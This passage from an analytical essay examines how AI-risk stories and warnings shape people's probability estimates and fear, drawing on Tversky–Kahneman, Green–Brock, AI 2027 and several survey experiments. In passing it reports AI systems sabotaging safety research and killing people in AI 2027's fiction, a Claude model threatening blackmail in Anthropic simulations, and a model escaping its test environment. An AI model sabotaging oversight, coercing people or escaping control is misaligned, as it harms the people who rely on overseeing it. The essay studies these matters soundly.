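The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that such errors largely disappear when people think about numbers of cases instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's way of thinking but not with his wish to reject the original findings. Tversky and Kahneman's own data fit that mixed verdict. In another version of the health question, 65% of students gave inconsistent percentages. The share giving inconsistent answers fell to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they were also asked for the number of men over 55. Rewording the question therefore helps a great deal with a health survey, but it is less clear what to count when the event is a superpower crisis or an AI takeover, which has no past cases.

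Other critics say that participants understood the words differently, perhaps taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman had an answer to this in a bet that didn't mention probability. They offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence of colours appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Red-green-red-red-red must appear whenever green-red-green-red-red-red does, so the shorter sequence is the better bet. Of the students who played for real money, 65% chose the longer one, which looks more like the die because it has more green.

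Another objection to the result with the forecasters is that none of them saw both statements, so none contradicted themselves. Perhaps those who saw only the suspension of relations hadn't thought of an invasion of Poland, and those who read about one saw a believable way for relations to collapse. In that case 0.47% may have been the better estimate for the pair, and 0.14% was too low for the suspension alone. The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates are inconsistent, but not which group was wrong. A detailed story about AI might similarly mislead a reader, or it might show them a possibility they had failed to imagine.

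### Imagining an outcome

Imagining an event can make it seem likelier, even without any new information. Just before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. Carroll reported in 1978 that those who had imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who had imagined a Ford victory did. In a second experiment, people who had imagined a good season for the University of Pittsburgh's football team expected it to reach a major bowl game more often than people who had imagined a bad season did.

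Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. If so, an outcome that is hard to picture should seem less likely after someone tries to picture it. Steven Sherman and colleagues found this in a 1985 study using an invented disease. Imagining familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, made students think they were more likely to catch it, but trying to imagine obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver, made them think it less likely.

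This may be part of why stories about AI affect people so differently. Carlsmith accepted the argument for AI risk but could picture only nanobots, and the danger felt abstract to him. A story about a theft, a committee vote and a disease uses things readers have seen before, at least on television. It should therefore raise their estimates of the probability more than a story about nanobots, even if the two outcomes are equally likely.

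Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this. In a 2005 book on expert political judgement, the psychologist Philip Tetlock described exercises in which specialists thought through several possible futures in detail, including some in which Canada broke up and some in which it stayed together. They came to see many of these futures as more likely, and the probabilities they gave to incompatible outcomes added up to more than 100%. The exercises had a larger effect on open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, than on experts who interpreted everything through one big idea.

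### Absorption in a story

A reader who becomes absorbed in a story pictures its events, feels for its characters and stops noticing the room. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock (2000) called this transportation and developed a questionnaire to measure it. In their first experiment, 97 people read a true story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl at a shopping mall in front of her older sister. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that fitted the story, for instance about how dangerous the world is and how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. In a second experiment, Green and Brock asked 69 readers to mark anything in the story that seemed false, and those who were more absorbed marked less.

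These results alone don't prove that absorption changes beliefs. Someone who already fears psychiatric patients may find it easier to become absorbed in a story about one. Green and Brock therefore ran a fourth experiment, with 258 participants, in which they gave some readers instructions that made absorption harder. Those readers were less absorbed and agreed less with the story. This is better evidence that absorption changes beliefs, although the readers reported their beliefs right after finishing. Researchers have only recently begun to run comparable experiments with texts about AI.

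Labelling the story as fact or as fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed readers were or what they believed afterwards. A disclaimer at the top of an AI scenario may therefore do little to stop it from changing a reader's mind. This matters because novelists and screenwriters choose events that make a good plot, so stories aren't a fair sample of what happens.

In a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky warned against treating fictional events as evidence. He had noticed that people who discuss the future of AI often begin with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. They know the films are fiction, but they compare other possibilities to them as they would to a historical case. Carlsmith, for example, first asked whether AI risk was like *I, Robot*.

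Audiences enjoy films about murderous robots, so studios would make them whether or not real robots were ever going to be dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the existence of a hundred such films should leave a person's estimate of the danger roughly unchanged. A film can still contain a good argument, but the viewer has to judge it separately from the plot.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent AI scenario, is harder to classify because it is a forecast written as a story. It was published in April 2025 in dated chapters, accompanied by graphs and research appendices. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland was a highly ranked forecaster. Scott Alexander, who writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that he volunteered part-time, rewrote their drafts to be more engaging. The team says that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring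 parts are ours".

In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, that do more and more of its research. China steals one of them early in 2027. Over that year the systems improve themselves until they are superintelligent, and employees find signs that the systems are sabotaging safety research. Somebody leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to continue development at full speed. Readers can choose between two endings. If the committee votes to race ahead, the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If it votes to slow down, the company has just enough time to build safer systems, and humanity survives.

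The authors chose to be this specific partly because they find most claims about the future "frustratingly vague". They also wanted others to be able to check their predictions later, and thought that working through every period would show them things they had missed. In Sun's *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, an interview about the method, Kokotajlo gives an example from the war games the team played while writing. A player suggested using advanced AI to build lie detectors that work. The team then realised for the first time that two governments could use them to check whether the other was keeping to a treaty, and that a president could use them to test officials' loyalty, which in the game led to a coup.

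Lifland gives another reason in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026), which is about the project. He says that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that more people read it to the end. That could help someone like Owen, who puts the risk at 30% and feels nothing. But Carroll's experiments suggest that making a scenario feel real will also raise readers' estimates of its likelihood, whether or not the story gives them any reason to.

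Kokotajlo distinguishes the scenario from fiction. He considers most fiction "dangerous to learn from" because its writers aren't trying to describe reality correctly, whereas his team asked at each point what would probably happen next. If they did this honestly, Yudkowsky's objection to fictional evidence has less force, because they didn't choose the events for drama. In that case, the story is evidence of what some well-informed people expected in 2025. Inference Magazine's review *AI 2027* recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction that tries to convince readers of its authors' beliefs.

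A writer who always chooses the likeliest next event will leave out unlikely events, even when at least one of them will probably happen. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. The likeliest outcome in any month is that nothing extraordinary happens, but over 30 months the chance of at least one such event is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the story "unrealistically smooth" for this reason and mentions wars, terrorist attacks and sudden regulation among the missing events. Because such shocks delay AI more than they speed it up, MIRI's comment put the most likely single story at the end of 2027 but the median at around 2030 or 2031.

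### What critics object to

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that the scenario relies on narrative technique where it should have relied on forecasting. He compares the effect to the Linda problem. He notes that the later systems appear without any real account of how someone could build them, and that at such moments the story moves to what the President has heard in a briefing. He welcomes the attempt to shake people out of passivity, but he thinks tales of imminent superintelligence help AI companies raise money and so speed up the race.

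Kokotajlo acknowledged to Sun that every added claim makes the scenario less likely and that the chance of "literally this scenario" is extremely small. Lifland recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. They argue that what really happens will broadly resemble it. Sun describes other critics of the format, Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang, who think the story hides how much people can still influence events and relies on its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable.

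The two endings were partly meant to prevent that impression. Lifland says the team worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were, and Kokotajlo hopes that a whole tree of scenarios would remove the illusion of certainty. Tetlock's experiments give some reason to doubt this, because his experts worked through several futures and came to find too many of them likely. A reader of both endings might similarly conclude that doom and a narrow escape are each very likely, without thinking any more about futures in which AI progress stalls. The team invited others to write such scenarios, but Kokotajlo says that its contest drew only about 15 entries, mostly poor ones. Some critics responded independently. In *My AI Predictions for 2027*, Lunt quotes Alexander's hope that readers will object and write their own version, and then does so.

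Detail in one part of a story can also make the vaguer parts seem credible. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on computer science and then deal with the killing in two or three vague paragraphs. He thinks *AI 2027*, his main example, underestimates how long it takes to move material around the world and how hard it is to prepare a global attack in secret. A reader who has followed fifty pages of plausible computing may not notice that the later account of the weapon lacks evidence. Vitalik Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, also concentrates on the later chapters, objecting to the assumption that the leading AI quickly gains "godlike economic and destructive powers".

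### How the forecast has held up

The story is specific enough that its writers can compare it with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In the story, the best score on a test of software repairs reached 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue rate was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

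By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, put the pace at 70 to 90%. They considered the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", very accurate. They found the next chapter, "China Wakes Up", less accurate because the Chinese government had apparently not merged its AI companies' research. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, says its biggest error was in predicting the public's attention to AI, though it also wonders whether it picked a poor measure.

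The forecasters are grading their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combine the measures. In February, averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given 75% or 84%. Still, very few AI forecasts are specific enough to grade.

The authors' dates have moved both later and earlier. When the story came out, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Lifland says many readers fixed on 2027 anyway, and in November 2025 the team added a note to the website to correct them. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, as did *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November. The forecasts below are for slightly different milestones, and the latest ones assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much.

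| Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI at least as good as top experts at nearly every mental task | Kokotajlo's median 2028 |
| Early 2026 | The same | Kokotajlo's median 2030, Lifland's 2035 |
| April 2026 | AI that a leading company would keep in preference to all its human programmers | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 (previously late 2029) |
| November 2026 | AI that a company would choose over the world's best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, according to all the authors |
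| November 2026 | AI better than top experts at nearly every mental task | 35–65% before 2028 |

The main reason for the November change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that, on this measure, reality is five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%.

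Anyone who dismissed *AI 2027* in 2025 because its dates seemed absurd now has good reason to reconsider. But its successful predictions are mostly about coding, money and computing power, where *AI 2027* described its forecast as best grounded, and it said its uncertainty increased substantially after 2026. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects on related grounds to the new dates. METR's evidence is about AI speeding up AI research, and people who expect superintelligence to take longer often accept that this will happen. They doubt that it will quickly lead to superintelligence, because AI might still lack data from other fields. Neither METR's report nor the accuracy of *AI 2027*'s early chapters is evidence that AI systems will want to kill anyone.

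### Ten steps and five routes

A natural way to resist a persuasive story is to list the steps it requires and multiply their probabilities. If a catastrophe needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, its probability is 0.8^10, or about 11%. Readers who find every step likely tend to expect a much higher figure, so multiplying is a useful correction.

Marcus multiplies probabilities to estimate the chance of the dark ending in *AI 2027*. He supposes that it needs eight independent developments and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. The product is 0.05^8, or about 4 in 100 billion, and he concludes that he is vastly more likely to be hit by an asteroid. His estimate depends almost entirely on the 5% he assumes for each development.

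| Chance of each development | Chance of all eight, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 4 in 100 billion |
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 95% | 66% |

Marcus's 5% now looks much too low for at least one of the eight. He thought reliable AI agents that truly advance AI research had only a small chance of arriving by the end of 2025. Whether or not they did, METR's estimate implies that AI was greatly speeding up research at Anthropic by late 2026. Marcus is right that a late step delays everything after it, but a delay changes the story's dates without making its ending impossible.

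The developments aren't independent either, as Marcus acknowledges when he says he assumes independence for simplicity. Suppose AI is equally likely to turn out easy or hard to improve, and each of the eight developments has a 90% chance if it is easy and a 10% chance if it is hard. Each development then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the eight chances gives 0.4%. The true probability that all eight happen is 0.5 × 0.9^8 + 0.5 × 0.1^8, or about 22%. To avoid this mistake, one has to ask how likely each step would be if all the previous ones had already happened.

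People also hesitate to call anything nearly certain. If ten steps each have a 98% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 82%, but somebody who cautiously puts each at 90% gets 35%. In August 2015 the American forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each. Trump won the nomination, and Yudkowsky later used the forecast as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith may have made a milder version of the same mistake. His 2021 estimate of 5% was the product of six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%), and he soon decided that it should be more than twice as high.

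Multiplying the probabilities of a story's steps also misleads when the outcome doesn't depend on those steps. China's theft of OpenBrain's system is essential to the plot of *AI 2027*, but an AI could take over without it. Lifland says the biological weapon isn't necessary either. He thinks human extinction is "overdetermined" once misaligned systems run everything, and the team picked one method because a story needs one. A critic who multiplies in the chance of the theft and the chance of the weapon is right that this particular story won't come true, which Kokotajlo already accepts. But the probability of extinction by AI also includes all the other ways it could happen.

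Several unlikely routes to a catastrophe can add up to a substantial risk. Suppose there are five independent routes, each with a 10% chance, which is roughly the chance of a ten-step chain at 80% per step. The chance of avoiding all five is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance of a catastrophe is about 41%. A person can therefore correctly judge each of five detailed stories unlikely and still face a chance of about two in five that at least one of them happens.

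Tversky and Kahneman noted in 1983 that when people think in scenarios, they tend to judge an outcome reached through a series of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. A good story can therefore lead readers to overestimate the chance of the events it describes while neglecting other ways of reaching the same end. Nobody can tell in general which error is larger, so someone badly frightened by *AI 2027* could still underestimate the chance of extinction.

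Adding up routes is as easy to abuse as multiplying steps. Five AI takeovers that differ only in the weapon used are not independent routes. Suppose they all require a superintelligence with goals of its own, which has a 20% chance of existing, and each has a 50% chance if it does. Each route still has a 10% chance, but together they come to 19%, not the 41% that independent routes would give, and listing more weapons could never raise the total above 20%. A person who feels obliged to give at least 10% to anything imaginable can also reach 88% by listing twenty routes and treating them as independent. Tetlock's experts, whose probabilities added up to more than 100%, made a similar mistake.

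Breaking a forecast into steps works best when every version of the outcome requires all of them. Almost any AI takeover requires that somebody builds a system capable of it, that the system tries, that people fail to stop it in time, and that it succeeds. A reader might finish *AI 2027* feeling that a takeover is more likely than not, but give these steps probabilities of 80%, 50%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the earlier steps have happened. Those probabilities multiply to 10%, so the reader should work out which of them he doesn't believe.

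The same test applies to refutations. If a critic convinces Ruth that China will never steal an American AI system, her 1% estimate for extinction by any route should barely change, even though *AI 2027* could no longer come true as written. If the critic convinces her that AI systems will never act against their makers' wishes, she should drop most of the 1%, leaving mainly the chance that people deliberately use AI to kill everyone.

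## Experiments on readers and listeners of AI warnings

Few people who hear a warning about AI judge how likely it is by multiplying the probabilities of its steps. Since 2023, researchers have tested how such warnings affect people, using a public talk, packets of articles, news headlines and short stories. Some studies asked participants for the probability of extinction, and others asked what they thought of AI's effect on society, how close a danger felt, or whether they supported a policy. Very few asked about fear. A warning can change one of these responses without changing the others.

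### Estimates of extinction after a talk

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argue that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. Soares presented this argument at Harvard on 11 March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes answering questions from Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there. Kestin raised counterarguments, for instance that language models learn from human writing and so may be better at interpreting human goals. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

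Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* how the audience's answers changed. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded".

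The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% using the midpoints, which overstates the change. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. A median can jump a whole range when one person near the middle moves to the next range.

| How much people had heard of the arguments before | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change, in percentage points |
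|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| "Expert level" | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Good arguments would move newcomers most, because people who had already weighed them had little left to learn. Bad arguments that are hard to answer on the spot, like the ones about ancient history that convinced Scott Alexander, would have the same effect. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, so their result could easily be chance.

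Confidence also rose, from an average of 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among people who had heard only a little about the subject. Kestin and Soares take this as evidence that people had really updated their beliefs. It probably is, but higher confidence doesn't show that the new estimates were better, because a persuasive speaker with a poor argument can also leave listeners more confident.

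The study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and the speaker, Soares, co-wrote both the book and the study. People who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may also feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The audience was also unusual, with a median of 50% before the talk, compared with 5% among the AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Unlike the Harvard poll, the 2023 question didn't ask people to assume unimpeded development. This matters because someone who expects governments to step in could answer 70% at Harvard and give a much lower figure for the overall risk.

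The study also provides little evidence about people who read the book, because they spend many more hours with its arguments and have nobody like Kestin to interrupt.

Written arguments had a smaller effect on a broader audience. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) describes a "casual little survey" of how Americans react to arguments for AI risk. According to PulseAugur's *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, a short AI-written summary, people who saw only the arguments raised their estimates by an average of 1.3%. Those who also saw counterarguments lowered their estimates more often than they raised them. Whether people answered with a text box, a slider or buttons affected both their first estimate and how much it changed. A shift of a few points after a warning may therefore be partly due to the answer format.

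### Opinions of AI and of its present harms

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether people see AI differently when writers describe it in human terms, in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They analysed answers from 815 Americans with no background in computer science, who completed surveys before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Four of the five reading packets were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. In the version that used human terms, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

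The fifth packet, which the researchers called "Doomsday", went to 97 participants. It contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on leaving Google, and a report by Anthropic on simulations in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair. These readers' opinion of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and their faith in safety testing fell by 0.32. Readers of the neutral packets became slightly more positive on both questions, so the Doomsday readers probably didn't change their answers just because they were answering a second time.

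The researchers reported the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if opinions had changed divided by the probability if they had not. It was about 37 for safety testing and over 147,000 for the effect on society. On loss of control, the question closest to the takeover scenarios, the data were about 1.5 times as likely if opinions had not changed, which is inconclusive.

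That result is hard to interpret because the two surveys used different statements about control. Those in the first survey were mild, such as that AI systems can influence people's opinions, while the second included stronger ones, such as that humans may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, by 0.14 points among Doomsday readers and by 0.29 to 0.75 among the others. The stronger wording probably lowered everyone's agreement, and the Doomsday packet may have partly offset this. If so, the packet raised agreement by 0.15 to 0.61 points compared with the neutral packets. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group, so their test could not detect such an effect.

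Human-like wording made little difference. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But they varied the wording only in the neutral packets, so a warning about a machine that "wants" power may still affect readers differently from one about a machine whose training leads it to acquire resources.

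Some critics worry that warnings of extinction distract people from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw no headlines. The others saw five, with short introductions, about extinction, AI's present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

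People who saw the extinction headlines rated AI's capability to cause a catastrophe higher, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently rate present harms lower. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result on the edge of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be chance. The study's title makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports, because the results don't rule out a small distraction from present harms.

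Distraction could still happen in institutions, which the experiments didn't test. A person can worry about extinction and biased software at once, but newspapers have limited space and research funds have limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

In every group, participants thought present harms more likely than a catastrophe within the next ten years. A photo caption in University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a news article about the research, summarized this as "we fear for our jobs more than we fear for our survival". But the results were ratings of capability, likelihood and impact, which don't measure fear. Ruth would say that job losses are far more likely than extinction, yet extinction still wakes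 her at three in the morning. Hoes and Gilardi recorded feelings toward AI in their second experiment, but their main article doesn't report those results.

### Vivid passages and personal stories

Several experiments compared more and less vivid accounts of a danger. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about a harm from AI, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Some versions followed a single victim, while others used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised readers' concern about AI risks, but the single-victim stories raised it more.

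Readers also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and the researchers' statistical analysis attributed the difference in concern to vividness. But the researchers didn't vary vividness separately, so pity for the victim could have made the stories both more vivid and more worrying. The most compelling story, about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, was invented, while all the others came from news reports. Readers' concern therefore didn't depend on whether the harm had happened.

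AI experts seem harder to persuade. In Severin Field's survey for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, respondents rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading one of four passages. The first was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The second was an excerpt about misaligned goals by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, and the third was Bill Joy's well-known essay on dangerous technologies. The fourth, for comparison, was a WIRED article about AI that didn't mention extinction.

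Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and no passage clearly had more effect than the others. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, though his reputation may have helped. One respondent complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

Field suggests that experts reacted alike because they hold firm and coherent worldviews. That may be true, but only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing only the final answers of two groups that size can reliably detect a difference of about 0.85 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely answers are spread). Knowing each person's earlier answers improves the comparison somewhat, but the study could still have missed a moderate effect of Aschenbrenner's scenario.

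Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system for a larger study, *The As-If Machine*. It asks people about their circumstances, starts a story in which an event affects them, and suggests phrases while they continue it. The events were not about AI. One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, used a story in which the writer has to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. The other, with 894, used a story in which a cyberattack on satellites disrupts the writer's day. After six or seven minutes of writing, people rated how easily they could imagine being affected and how relevant the issue felt to their lives.

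The comparison groups either read a story by an expert on the same broad issue or used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows how much higher the personal-story group scored, in standard deviations.

| Issue and measure | Compared with reading a written story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: how close it felt | 0.36 | 0.80 |
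| Science funding: policy attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (could be chance) |
| Satellite security: how close it felt | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: policy attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effect on closeness was similar for both issues, but attitudes changed much more on satellites. Ashkinaze and colleagues think people already had settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. Their data fit that explanation, but the two experiments also used different questions about attitudes. The comparison with a written story is harder to interpret for science funding, because one group read about a girl whose cancer was cured while the other wrote about delayed care. The stories therefore differed in subject and mood as well as in whether they were about the participants themselves.

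Details helped some participants picture the event, but others rejected them. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the science-funding story working and for it failing. The most common complaint about the satellite story was that it was implausible, and one writer found it "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other participants became so absorbed in their own problems that they stopped thinking about the policy.

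If the method works for AI takeover, it might help Owen feel the danger he already accepts, but it isn't clear whether it would also raise his estimate of how likely a takeover is. The researchers didn't ask people how likely they thought a satellite attack was or how afraid they were of one. Picturing an attack more clearly may make a person think it more probable, as Carroll's election experiment suggests, or may help them understand the harm without changing how probable they think the attack is.

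### Fear and policy support

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, an Oxford master's dissertation by Johanna Roniger, comes closest to testing Ruth's problem. It describes an experiment on 1,200 Americans, some of whom read one of three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. There was also a control group. Roniger asked readers what emotions they had felt, how great they thought the risk was, and how likely a catastrophe was within five and ten years.

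The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Of its readers, 9% gave the existential risk the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. They were also a third as likely as the control group to give the lowest rating. According to Roniger's analysis, fear was the main reason. But she measured fear and perceived risk in the same sitting, so the article may have convinced some readers first and frightened them as a result. Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which reduced its effect.

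All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, so fear was not necessary for policy support. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Those readers were also more likely to think that regulation would work. The frightening article increased support the most for a six-month pause in some AI development.

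Roniger calls the work "highly imperfect" and says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. When asked about the design, she agreed that her articles must have differed in ways other than emotion.

Consultants who test campaign messages have less reason to separate fear from belief. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recorded how conservative and liberal focus groups reacted to messages about AI risk in July and August 2026. The consultancy recommended starting with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then discussing an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and raising future catastrophe last. Such tests help a campaign choose its words, but a message can do well in them without changing anyone's estimate of the danger.

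The table shows which of the experiments asked about probability and which asked about fear.

| Study | Probability or likelihood of catastrophe | Fear | Other main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kestin and Soares | Yes, in seven ranges | No | Confidence, whether the risk should be a global priority |
| Hou and colleagues | No | No | AI's effect on society, safety testing, loss of control |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Yes, as a rating from 1 to 10 | Feelings toward AI, in one experiment | AI's capability to cause harm, impact of the harm |
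| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* | No | No | Agreement with nine statements about AI |
| Ward and colleagues | No | No, only concern | Vividness of the story |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | No | No | Closeness, policy attitudes |
| Roniger | Yes | Yes | Size of the risk, support for regulation and a pause |

The Existential Risk Observatory came close to measuring both. It asked people for the percentage chance of human extinction and their concern about AI on a scale from 0 to 10, before and after they saw media items about the risk. But "concern" can also mean thinking that something matters, and Owen, who is very concerned about AI in that sense, could truthfully answer 9.

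No published study appears to have measured fear and credence in the same people over several weeks. This is a serious gap, because ten minutes of fear is an ordinary reaction to a frightening text, and Ruth's trouble is that she still wakes at three long after she finished reading.

### A study that could follow fear and credence over weeks

Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of four texts. The first would report new evidence about AI risk in plain language, and the second would present the same evidence through a story about one family. The third would tell a similar story without any new evidence, and the fourth would be an article on another subject. If the second text frightened people more than the first, the story would explain the difference, because the evidence is the same. Comparing the third text with the fourth would show whether a story can frighten people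 without changing their estimates of the risk.

Participants would answer the same questions before reading, straight afterwards, and again after one, four and twelve weeks:

1. What is the probability, as a percentage, that AI causes human extinction this century?
2. How afraid of this have you been in the past week, from 0 to 10?
3. How much fear do you think that probability deserves, from 0 to 10?
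4. On how many nights in the past week did the thought keep you awake?

Existing questionnaires could supply some of the wording. *Suspicious of AI?*, a study of conspiracy beliefs about AI, asked people to rate how true it was that AI often made them afraid for their own safety. Researchers would need to mention extinction, since someone afraid of a driverless car accident could also agree with that statement.

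Subtracting the third answer from the second gives each person's excess fear by their own standard. If Ruth answers 7 and 3, her excess is 4, and if Owen answers 1 and 8, his is −7. An average would be misleading, because a story could make some readers too afraid and others not afraid enough, by their own standards, and still leave the average at zero. The researchers should count how many people have a large gap in each direction.

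Suppose a story raises both credence and fear on the first day. The later answers could then distinguish several possibilities.

| Credence after four weeks | Fear after four weeks | What probably happened |
|---|---|---|
| Back to its old level | Back to its old level | The story had only a brief effect |
| Still higher | Back to its old level | People kept the belief and lost the feeling, so more of them resemble Owen |
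| Back to its old level | Still higher | The feeling outlasted the belief, so more of them resemble Ruth |
| Still higher | Still higher | The story had a lasting effect, and the third question shows whether the fear exceeds what people think it deserves |

News during those weeks would affect all four groups, so comparing them would still show the texts' effects. Repeated surveys could keep the subject in people's minds, so the researchers should have some participants in each group answer only before reading and after twelve weeks. They would also need to check whether frightened people were more likely to drop out.

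To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, researchers would need about 390 people in each group to finish the study. If 30% drop out, they would have to recruit about 560 per group, or 2,240 across four groups, plus the participants who answer only twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more people than that for their third experiment alone.

Even this study would be too small to measure rare, long-lasting distress. In the 2016 survey of LessWrong readers, 0.9% of respondents said they had worried about Roko's basilisk for a month or more. At that rate, a group of 560 would include about five such people, too few for researchers to tell whether a story had doubled the number. An ethics committee would probably also insist on excluding people with severe anxiety, who seem most likely to be affected. Researchers would learn more about them by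 following people who come across the warnings on their own, such as therapy clients.

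## How frightening claims about AI spread

In the experiments on AI warnings, researchers chose what each participant read. Outside a laboratory, people mostly read what others have passed on, and they pass on some claims far more often than others. A warning may become familiar because the evidence for it is good, or because it alarms people into repeating it.

### Memes

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for anything in culture that people copy from one another, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a way of making pots. He compared memes with genes. If people copy one idea more often and more accurately than another, and remember it for longer, it will become more common, whether or not it is true or does them any good. One of his examples was hellfire, an idea he thought had lasted because it frightens people so much. (The everyday sense of the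 word, a joke picture on the internet, is much narrower.)

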